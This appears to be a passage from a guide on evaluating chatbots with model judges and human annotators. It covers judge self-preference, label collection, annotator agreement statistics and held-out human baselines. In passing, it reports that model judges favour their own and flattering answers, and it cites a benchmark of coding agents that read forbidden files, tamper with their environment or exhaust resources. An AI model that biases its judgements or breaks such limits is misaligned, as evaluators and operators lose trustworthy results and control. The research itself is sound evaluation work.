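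Revising the answer keys did little to reduce the largest source of bias. The share of wrong answers, as judged by o3-mini, fell only from 12.3% to 10.8%. This may be partly because the original author made the final decision on each answer. The evaluator can avoid the problem entirely when a program can compute the answer, as it can for the shop's refunds.

Dilution also leaves some advantage to the most biased model. Across the three translation benchmarks, the average rank is 1.40 for Gemini, 1.42 for GPT and 1.49 for Claude. Claude's average is 1.67 on the two benchmarks it did not make. Including its own benchmark removes most of the gap between Claude and the others, so it's better not to have the models under test write the questions.

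### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge can favour its own answers even if it had no part in writing the test. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) defines self-preference as scoring one's own outputs higher than others' when human annotators consider them equally good. The human comparison is essential because the best model in a group should prefer its own answers most of the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-preference often increases with a model's size and ability, and examines how much of it reflects better answers.

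*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank that outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, so a simple count of wins would not have shown this bias. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for the order of the answers and for how generous each judge was.

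These judges showed the bias without knowing who had written the answers, so hiding the names is not enough to remove it. Showing the names slightly reduced the bias. The researchers describe it as an affinity for a certain kind of output, since the judge doesn't seem to need to identify itself as the author.

This kind of bias could extend to similar models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found a preference in nine of the 12 pairings between different models based on Qwen. A newer or smaller model from the same family may therefore not be an independent judge.

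Self-preference does the most harm when the competing answer is clearly better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a judge that preferred the models' output to an employee's acceptable work would be choosing the worse answer.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of these tests that suggests how this bias could arise. After seeing many examples of Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart that was too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer's version was clean and simple. If a model makes crowded charts because it treats more information as better, it may also favor crowded charts when it grades them.

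### Reducing the bias

The most direct remedy is to use different models to write the test, take it and grade it. If the shop is choosing between a chatbot that runs on GPT and one that runs on Claude, models from other developers should write the questions and judge the answers. If the shop can replace only the question writer or the judge, the translation results suggest replacing the judge. If the questions have an answer key, the shop should check the key first.

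How much separation the shop needs depends on how close the candidates are in quality. Xu and colleagues also had their three models each write and grade a Bemba test for three weaker open-weight models, and all three tests ranked the weaker models in the same order. Self-bias matters more when candidates are nearly equal, which is also when it is hardest to measure. In Chinese-to-English translation, almost every grade was close to the maximum of 6, which left little room for bias to show. On Claude's benchmark, Claude scored 5.63 and Gemini 5.58. Such a small difference is weak evidence about quality, but it still determines which model ranks first, and each of the three models again gave itself the highest score.

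Using several models to write the test is worthwhile even without Silencer's weighting, provided that the evaluator looks at the results on each model's questions before averaging them. If GPT scores higher on GPT's questions and Claude scores higher on Claude's, the average hides the disagreement. Selecting varied questions can reduce the bias further, especially in languages that the test-writing models write poorly.

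The shop should also run the comparison on questions from real customers and check whether the ranking holds. This tests the effect of the synthetic questions but doesn't detect a biased judge, since the grading-only biases of −0.30 to −0.44 arose on human-written texts. People have to label a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them to detect that bias, and the same labels can help correct the judge's scores.

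## Collecting human labels

The shop could ask its staff to label 200 chatbot answers as good or bad, but how useful the labels are will depend on several choices made before anyone starts.

### What the label means

An annotator can judge whether an answer is correct, how good it is, or whether it is better than another answer. These judgements can conflict. Suppose the chatbot replies "No" to the customer who bought her shoes 40 days ago. The answer is correct but curt, and an annotator asked which answer is better might choose a friendly paragraph that wrongly promises a refund.

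Preferences are quick to collect, but *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that they under-represent factual errors and inconsistency. If the shop mainly worries about false promises, it should ask annotators directly about correctness and collect their opinions on tone as a separate label. Separate labels also show which judgements are more subjective. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators agreed more about which text had better content than about which better matched a writer's style.

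A rating scale with many options can add noise. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of medical answers, merged "agree" with "partially agree" and did the same for disagreement, because the finer distinction made expert ratings more variable without adding anything useful.

### Guidelines and a pilot round

Without written guidelines, each annotator has to invent their own rule for difficult cases. The shop's guidelines should specify how to label a response that gives the right deadline but the wrong postage charge, or one that asks for the delivery date instead of answering. They should include a reason with each verdict, so that annotators can apply it to cases nobody foresaw.

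A detailed rubric can still leave an important case undecided. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists were given written descriptions of every point on eight five-point scales, and practised together for 90 minutes. On the scale for how clearly a response stated the model's limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, and reserved high marks for responses that explicitly reminded the user that an AI had written them. Another thought a response did enough if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. One more sentence in the rubric could have made their ratings consistent, but whoever wrote it would have had to choose between two defensible standards.

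A pilot round can expose gaps in the guidelines before the evaluator has spent the budget. Several annotators label the same small set, compare their answers and revise the guidelines. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) did not include this step. A non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items and agreed little more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the next version, the paper recommends fewer labels, criteria that annotators can check, and a test of human agreement before anyone uses the labels to score a judge.

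The pilot can also supply questions to check that later annotators understand the task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 15 people label the same 19 quotes. They then took check questions for the main study from the cases on which 13 or 14 people agreed.

### Who annotates

Crowd workers are people who take small paid tasks through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They suit labels that depend on how ordinary people react, such as whether an answer sounds rude. Trained annotators are better at applying long guidelines consistently. Experts are necessary when other annotators would miss a mistake, such as a plausible but dangerous answer about medication.

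How well experts agree depends on what they are rating. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user but 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user had said. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated analyses of financial reports, and their agreement on qualities such as conciseness was generally close to chance.

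The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues also often disagreed. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the responses. They disagreed most over responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over ADHD. In interviews, one said that avoiding harm came first, another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture.

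Averaging ratings from more experts reduces the effect of individual quirks. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each simulated counselling session. On four of the five scales, reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert's rating and 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel's average. These figures are approximate because different experts rated different sessions. An average can also be reliable but represent a standard that none of the experts would accept, and Jafari and colleagues fear this happens in mental health.

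### Blinding, independence and adjudication

Blinding means hiding which system wrote an answer, so that the system's reputation can't affect annotators' ratings. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Different groups saw the same comments with different labels.

| Label on the comment | Average rating of comments with a logical fallacy |
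|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Naming the source made little difference to the ratings of sound comments, so an evaluator who checked only good answers might conclude that blinding was unnecessary and then collect biased ratings of bad ones. Hiding the name may not be enough, because an answer can contain a phrase that identifies it as AI-written. The shop should remove such phrases if they have no bearing on the annotator's label, and show competing answers in random order.

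Annotators should also work independently. If the second annotator sees the first one's label, agreement between them is weaker evidence that the label is right. Once both have finished, they can discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide, which is called adjudication. Mughal and Bilal did this when they labelled publications for their review.

Adjudication corrects slips and misreadings, but it can also make a contested question look settled. The shop should store the original labels alongside the final one, because it will need them to measure agreement.

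### More items or more annotators

An evaluator who has *K* annotators label each of *N* items must pay for *N* × *K* labels. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the evaluator could have one person label each of 1,000 answers, or 20 people label each of 50.

More items are better if the shop only wants an average, such as how polite its chatbot is overall. Suppose different people label each item. The variance of the average, a measure of its random error, is:

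σ²(items)/*N* + σ²(noise)/(*NK*)

The first term comes from differences between items and the second from random variation in the labels. A fixed budget sets *NK* and therefore the second term, so only increasing *N* reduces the total, and the best choice is one annotator per item.

Getting a dependable label for each item can require many annotators. Suppose 60% of people would call a particular answer polite. A majority of three random annotators will call it impolite 35% of the time, compared with 32% for five annotators and 15% for 25. On subjective tasks with many such items, a system's score can depend on who happened to label its outputs. This can hide or reverse a small difference between two systems. A majority vote also discards information, since a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

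Even so, three to five annotators per item is a common choice. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, trace it to research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation. To test other choices, they simulated one system that gave ratings in the same proportions as people did and another that was slightly worse, then checked which combinations of *N* items and *K* annotators per item were enough to tell the two apart. On each of their datasets, at least one way of scoring the systems needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, almost always with more than ten annotators per item.

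The best split between more items and more annotators per item depends on what the score measures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items for measuring how often a system matches the majority, and more annotators for measuring how well it matches the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common scores.

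### Annotators with habits

These simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, a strict annotator is usually strict on item after item. If the same *K* people label everything, the variance of the average gains a third term:

σ²(items)/*N* + σ²(annotators)/*K* + σ²(noise)/(*NK*)

Only adding annotators can reduce the middle term, however many items each one labels. When the same people rate two chatbots, their general strictness largely cancels out of the comparison, but any preference for one chatbot's style remains.

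In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such habits on DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people all rated for safety. They repeatedly drew random samples from these ratings, either choosing new annotators for each conversation, which ignores habits, or choosing one group of annotators and using it for every conversation.

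| How the systems are scored | Total labels | Best *K*, habits ignored | Best *K*, habits modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the system's and the annotators' spread of ratings | 1,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Match with the majority label | 5,000 | 40 | 40 |

Ignoring habits also made the results look more certain. For matches with the majority, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good) was 0.019 when the analysis ignored habits and 0.045 when it included them.

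The increase from 40 to 100 applies to some scores on one dataset and is not a general rule. The true optimum could be higher, since 100 was the largest number tested. On a dataset of toxic comments, the best number of annotators per comment for the same score rose from 9 to 20, and one was best for matching the majority. With 100 annotators per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only ten conversations, which can't represent everything people ask a chatbot.

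The choice of score can matter more than the number of labels. When Pandita and colleagues made the two simulated systems more alike, 50,000 labels on DICES were too few to reliably tell them apart by how often each matched the majority, but 2,500 were enough with the score based on the spread of ratings. The systems produced ratings, as a model judge does, so these figures are a better guide to testing a judge than to comparing chatbots.

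This suggests that the shop should have two or three people check each answer against the returns policy and spend the rest of the budget on more answers. It should consider using ten or more annotators per answer to judge politeness, since reasonable people differ on it.

### Showing annotators a model's suggestions

Evaluators could try to save money by having a model label each item first and asking people to correct the labels. Schroeder and colleagues at MIT tested this with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The annotators identified themes in 400 quotes from community conversations, 200 about health and vaccines in New York and 200 about local issues in Boston. Five people labelled each quote in each version of the task, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

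Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw themes proposed by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, as text or as highlighted options. Suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotes, annotators took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions reported greater confidence.

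The annotators also adopted most of the suggestions they saw. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. One reason for getting vaccinated, "basing decisions on data", was assigned to 19 quotes instead of 4, so the suggestions would have changed a researcher's conclusions about the community as well as the model's score.

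The table shows how well each model's labels matched the majority's on the New York quotes, measured by F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found.

| Model | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Neither model had changed. The higher scores are circular, because the model influenced the reference answers and then received marks for matching them. Suppose a model agrees with independent annotators on a share *m* of items. If annotators who see its suggestions abandon their own answer in a share *a* of the remaining cases, its measured agreement becomes:

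*m* + *a*(1 − *m*)

With *a* = 0.6, a model that really agrees on 50% of items appears to agree on 80%, and one that really agrees on 70% appears to agree on 88%. If each model helps make its own reference answers, the 20-point difference between them shrinks to 8 points.

Some suggestions may have improved the labels by pointing out themes that annotators had missed. How often is unknown, because the experiment had no independent record of the right themes. Even if the labels improved, they would not be a fair test of the model that suggested them. Agreement between annotators is no longer reassuring either, since they may agree only because they saw the same suggestion. On the New York quotes, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and as many as 38% with them.

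These annotators were crowd workers on a subjective task, and experts might resist suggestions more. The shop can avoid the problem by collecting test labels before showing annotators any model output except the answer they are judging. If it can't do that for every label, it should at least have a random sample labeled without model help and check how much those labels differ from the assisted ones.

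### Crowd workers who secretly use models

Some annotators use a language model without telling the evaluator. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used one to summarise texts. Later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* put the figure at about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making one harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that figure by about half.

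Those estimates are old, and they come from writing tasks, which are especially easy to hand to a model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed the use of language models. This figure doesn't measure how many workers used them. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed it, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.

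Of the 44, 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style and 28 had noticed unusually fast work. Both signs are unreliable, and a label chosen from a list has no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect copied labels without knowing the right answers.

The evaluator first has a model label the items. If the task is to mark toxic comments, for example, the evaluator looks at only the comments that the model called toxic. A worker's score on these is how often the worker agrees with a colleague about the same comment, minus how often the worker's label for one comment matches the colleague's label for a different one.

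Suppose half of these comments really are toxic and honest workers label them correctly 80% of the time. Two honest workers give the same comment matching labels with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but their labels for different comments match only half the time, so the score is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. A worker who copies the model marks every comment as toxic, which matches an honest worker's label half the time whether the comments are the same or different, so the score is 0.

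Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels after replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or mostly repeated the most common label. The method's AUC, the chance that it scores a real worker higher than a cheat, was between 0.85 and 0.94 on four tasks. The method helped most when people compared two model answers, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. For toxicity, the AUC improved only from 0.89 to 0.91.

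The method works best when the evaluator's model resembles the one the cheats use. It may miss a worker who forms an opinion first and then mixes it with the model's answer. Some real workers also scored below the average cheat, so a low score justifies a closer look but not withholding pay. More fundamentally, the method needs honest workers to have information in common that the model lacks. If a model labels items just as people do, the scores can't distinguish copying from careful work.

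### What annotators overvalue

Honest annotators can still respond to the wrong features of an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

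Confident wording reduced the odds that annotators reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It did not noticeably change how much they said they trusted the model or agreed with its judgement, so asking them whether they felt persuaded would not have revealed the effect. This fits the earlier finding in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators preferred assertive answers and that assertiveness distorted their reports of errors.

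The evidence on length and formatting is weaker. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from different models. It warns that people may prefer longer answers and those with more emojis even when the information is no better, but it does not measure how often this happens on the site. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the version with Markdown formatting in 57% of 60 comparisons, which is consistent with no preference. Four of the five model judges chose the Markdown version almost every time.

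People and model judges also differ on flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that people favoured sycophantic answers about 50% of the time, while model judges favoured them about 75% to 85% of the time. Human labels are therefore useful for checking a model judge's bias towards formatting and flattery, but less useful for checking confident answers that leave something out.

A checklist can help annotators notice omissions if someone writes it before seeing any answers. For a question about refunds, the shop could list the deadline, the effect of membership and the £4 postage deduction, and have annotators mark each one as right, wrong or missing. A confident answer that omits the deduction would then lose a mark even if the annotator liked it.

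## Measuring agreement and handling disagreement between annotators

Evaluators often measure how much two annotators agree on the same chatbot answers to decide whether the labels are good enough to serve as a test oracle. Agreement is easy to misread, because it can be low for several reasons and high even when both annotators are wrong.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items to which both annotators give the same label. It doesn't account for agreement by chance, so two annotators who pass every answer without reading it score 100%.

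Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each label, then:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 answers, and each passes 50. Two people who passed half the answers at random would both pass 25% and both fail 25%, so chance agreement, *P*ₑ, is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If each annotator passes 90 answers instead and they still agree on 90, *P*ₑ rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.44. Researchers call this drop the prevalence effect because it depends on how common each label is.

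| Answers each annotator passes | Both pass | Both fail | They disagree | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 95 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) explains *D*ₑ as the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled the labels across items. In the second row of the table, *D*ₒ is 0.10. The 200 ratings are 180 passes and 20 fails, so a random pair differs with probability 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.18, and alpha is about 0.45. For two annotators and two labels, alpha and kappa are usually this close. Alpha also works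 with more annotators, missing labels and rating scales, where a 4 and a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

Neither score works if everyone gives every item the same label. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave every item the top mark on one scale. They agreed perfectly, but kappa was undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero.

### When failures are rare

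Researchers often treat a low kappa with high raw agreement as a quirk of the formula. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares model judges with human annotators on whether coding agents broke rules. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on reading forbidden files, but −0.01 on tampering with the system's environment and −0.02 on exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the negative scores mostly to how rare these two violations were.

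In the bottom row of the table above, each annotator failed five answers, but they never failed the same answer. This suggests that the labels are useless if the shop wants to identify bad answers, even though the annotators agreed 90% of the time.

Researchers don't agree on which score to use in such cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its labels are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a study of how models respond to people with psychosis, chooses kappa because of skewed labels. With two labels, PABAK equals 2*P*ₒ − 1, which is 0.80 for every row of the table, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Publishing the counts themselves is safest. In the middle row, they show that one annotator failed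 only half of the answers that the other failed.

### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

Many studies use a minimum score for "good" agreement, but the minimum varies. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses a kappa of 0.60, though it acknowledges that many texts recommend 0.80. *PHMForge* (2026) uses an alpha of 0.70. Labels that scored 0.65 would therefore pass in the first study and fail in the second.

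A fixed cut-off also does not account for the prevalence effect. Suppose two annotators each judge 95% of good answers and 95% of bad answers correctly, and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are bad, their kappa will be about 0.81. If only 5% are bad, it will be about 0.45, although the annotators are just as accurate. The drop still matters, because half the answers each annotator marks as bad will be good.

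How much agreement an evaluator needs depends on how much harm a wrong label could do. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) argues that a kappa below 0.80 is a reason to question the reliability of firearms examiners, whose judgements can help convict someone. It also quotes Cohen, who considered it trivial to show that kappa is above zero. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two chatbots is more polite on average could accept a lower kappa.

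### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose both annotators overlook the rule that members have 45 days to return shoes. They will agree on every question about members and be wrong on many of them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. To find a shared mistake, the shop needs another check, such as having a third person compare a sample of labels with the policy.

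When a trusted right answer exists, there is little reason to use an agreement score. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that in that case, an evaluator choosing a judge should directly measure how many good and bad outputs the judge classifies correctly.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret without more information. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation, and identified five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look the same in the final labels but need different remedies. An annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or the guidelines may not cover the case. The customer may have left out the delivery date, so nobody can tell whether the answer is right. Two annotators may have different ideas of what is polite.

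Several checks help to separate these causes:

- **Repeat some items.** If an annotator labels the same answer differently a week later, the cause is probably carelessness or indecision.
- **Ask for reasons.** In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations made sense. A label that its own author no longer accepts is probably an error, while two labels with sound explanations suggest a real difference of opinion.
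- **Look at the direction of the differences.** Careless mistakes go both ways, while strictness only lowers marks.
- **Revise the guidelines and label new items.** If agreement rises, the old guidelines were part of the problem. The items should be new because annotators may remember what they decided about the old ones.

A negative alpha can be a sign that annotators disagree systematically. Random labels give an alpha of about 0, but if one annotator always gives a 2 and another always gives a 4, alpha is well below 0. In Jafari and colleagues' study of three psychiatrists, alpha was −0.203 on one of the eight scales. The psychiatrists' average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Different views of good care could produce such a consistent gap, but carelessness would not.

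*PHMForge*, a benchmark for agents that maintain industrial equipment, handles disputed items one at a time. Two experts each rated 30 scenarios and differed by at least two points on seven of them. For each of the seven, both experts first reread the scenario after seeing the other's score. If they still disagreed, they discussed it with a third person, and the team revised or rejected the scenario. Rereading lets experts correct their own slips, and discussion can reveal that the scenario is unclear.

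### Comparing a judge with a held-out human

Low human agreement can make a model look better than people. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on datasets for comparing how well models represent the meaning of text. When two people sorted scientific papers into groups, their groupings agreed no better than chance and scored 49.2 out of 100 against the dataset's labels. On a similar task with articles about cities, people agreed closely and scored 97.6. Models scored higher than people on the scientific papers, but El Assadi and colleagues warn that such "superhuman" scores may come from reproducing patterns in the labels.

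He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined how this happens with model judges. They reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks, taking the judge that each original study had reported as the best:

| Benchmark | Items | Human ratings per item | What people rated | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | Adequacy of content, conciseness, fluency | GPT-4-turbo |
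| Commit messages, which describe a change to code | 400 | 6 | How well they explain what changed and why | GPT-4 |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | Readability | Mistral Large |

The original studies followed the common practice of comparing the judge with a pooled label. He et al. used the median of the human ratings as that label and added a *held-out human baseline*, for which they compared each annotator's ratings with the median of the other annotators' ratings. This baseline shows how well a person would do at the judge's task.

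They also sorted the commit messages into three *consensus strata* with high, partial and low human agreement. A message was in the high group if all six people gave it the same rating, the partial group if the ratings spanned one point, and the low group if they spanned two or more. The low group contained 45% of messages for the "what" ratings and 50% for the "why" ratings. Human agreement within this group, measured by alpha, was only 0.24 for "what" and 0.40 for "why", compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for all messages.

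In the other two benchmarks, only 3% to 12% of items had low consensus. These shares aren't directly comparable, because each benchmark needed its own definition of consensus. Two annotators are more likely to differ by two points in a group of six than in a group of three. Even so, the high-consensus group made up less than two-thirds of the items on every measure.

Over all items, the judges fell below the held-out human baseline in each of the nine comparisons, with Java and Python summaries treated separately. The table gives five of them, measured by alpha.

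| What people rated | Agreement between people | Held-out human and pooled label | Judge and pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Summary content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit message, "what" | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit message, "why" | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge seems to beat people if one compares it with the second column, but not with the third. Its shortfall against the held-out human was not statistically significant in these two rows, so GPT-4 may be about as good as one person at rating the "why". (Whether it could replace annotators is a separate test.)

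### How a pooled label flatters the judge

The second and third columns differ because pooling smooths out individual quirks. Suppose each rating is the item's quality plus the annotator's own random error, and both have a variance of 1. The correlation between two annotators is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. Averaging six annotators cuts the variance of the error to 1/6, so a seventh person's correlation with the average is:

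1 / √(2 × (1 + 1/6)) ≈ 0.65

The seventh person is no better than the others but appears to be, because their correlation with the average of the others is 0.65, while the correlation between two individuals is 0.50. A judge gets the same advantage when an evaluator compares it with a pooled label but compares people only with each other. The held-out baseline corrects this by comparing each person with the average of the other five, which also gives a correlation of about 0.65.

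Most of GPT-4's apparent success on disputed commit messages comes from comparing GPT-4 with a pooled label but people with each other. On messages with low consensus about the "why", GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. The held-out human's agreement with the pooled label was 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06.

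He and colleagues consider four annotators the minimum for the correction, because with three, each held-out annotator is compared with a pooled label from only two others, which removes little of the noise.

### How choosing disputed items makes people look worse

Even with a fair baseline, agreement rates can mislead if the evaluator keeps only the answers on which annotators disagree. Suppose two annotators label answers as pass or fail. Their agreement on the selected answers is 0%, but any other label must match one of theirs, so a third person's agreement with the two annotators averages 50%, as would a coin toss's. The comparison favors the judge because the evaluator selected answers for the annotators' differences, including their slips, but not for the judge's.

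GPT-4-turbo seemed to benefit from this on code summaries whose content people disputed. Its agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out human baseline was close to zero. Its lead of 0.43 over that baseline in both languages was statistically significant and remained after the correction for pooling.

He and colleagues then treated one of the three human ratings as the judge's and used the other two to identify disputed summaries. On these summaries, the human judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30. Such a lead therefore can't show that a judge is better than people, because an ordinary annotator gets one too.

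With six annotators, researchers can use one group's ratings to choose the items and the other group's to measure agreement. He et al. did this for the commit messages, selecting the disputed items from three annotators' ratings and testing the judge against the other three. In this test, GPT-4's lead on the "why" shrank to 0.03.

The same selection overstates how well people do on items with high consensus. If all six annotators gave the same rating, the human baseline is 1.00 by definition, and almost any judge will score lower. When He and colleagues defined this group without the held-out person's rating, the human baseline fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly worse, but the gap was smaller. The comparison over all items avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that people outperformed the judges.

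### Newer judges and a single score

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several model verdicts. None consistently improved on the original judges, and each agreed more closely with the pooled label in at most four of the nine comparisons. But CodeVisionary, one of the combined methods, scored 0.52 on readability, compared with 0.40 for the held-out human and 0.28 for the original judge, although its lead over the human was not significant in the main analysis.

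To rank judges by a single number, He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement*. For each item *i*, let *C*ᵢ be the average distance between two people's ratings, *D*ᵢ the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and *R*ᵢ the same distance for a scorer who picks ratings at random in the proportions people use. The item's weight is *w*ᵢ = max(0, *R*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ), and the score is:

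Σ *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *D*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ)

A random scorer gets 0, and one that reaches human-level agreement gets 1. If people use all five points of a scale equally often, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2. An item rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0 because those people agree less than random scorers would. A judge that gives both of the first two items a 4 scores 0.60.

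This score avoids pooled labels and arbitrary boundaries between groups. But since it mostly ignores disputed items, a high score is not evidence that a judge handles them well. He and colleagues recommend publishing the score alongside the results for each consensus group, and leaving disputed items to people.

### When more than one label is reasonable

The held-out baseline still assumes that each annotator would accept only one answer. But an annotator may find two answers reasonable, depending on how they read the instructions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Most labelling tasks force the annotator to choose one answer, so the label doesn't record whether they found another acceptable.

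Suppose the shop asks ten people whether the reply "No, returns close after 30 days" is rude. In one case, five people are sure it is rude and five are sure it isn't. In another, all ten think either answer is reasonable, and five happen to choose "rude". The recorded labels are identical:

| | Share who choose "rude" | Share who find "rude" reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps of five | 50% | 50% |
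| Ten people who could go either way | 50% | 100% |

If the shop wants to block any reply that at least three-quarters of people could reasonably call rude, it should block the reply in the second case but not in the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish the two cases unless the task is *fully specified*, meaning that its instructions cover what to do when several answers seem right. Adding the option "could reasonably be either" would be enough to distinguish them here.

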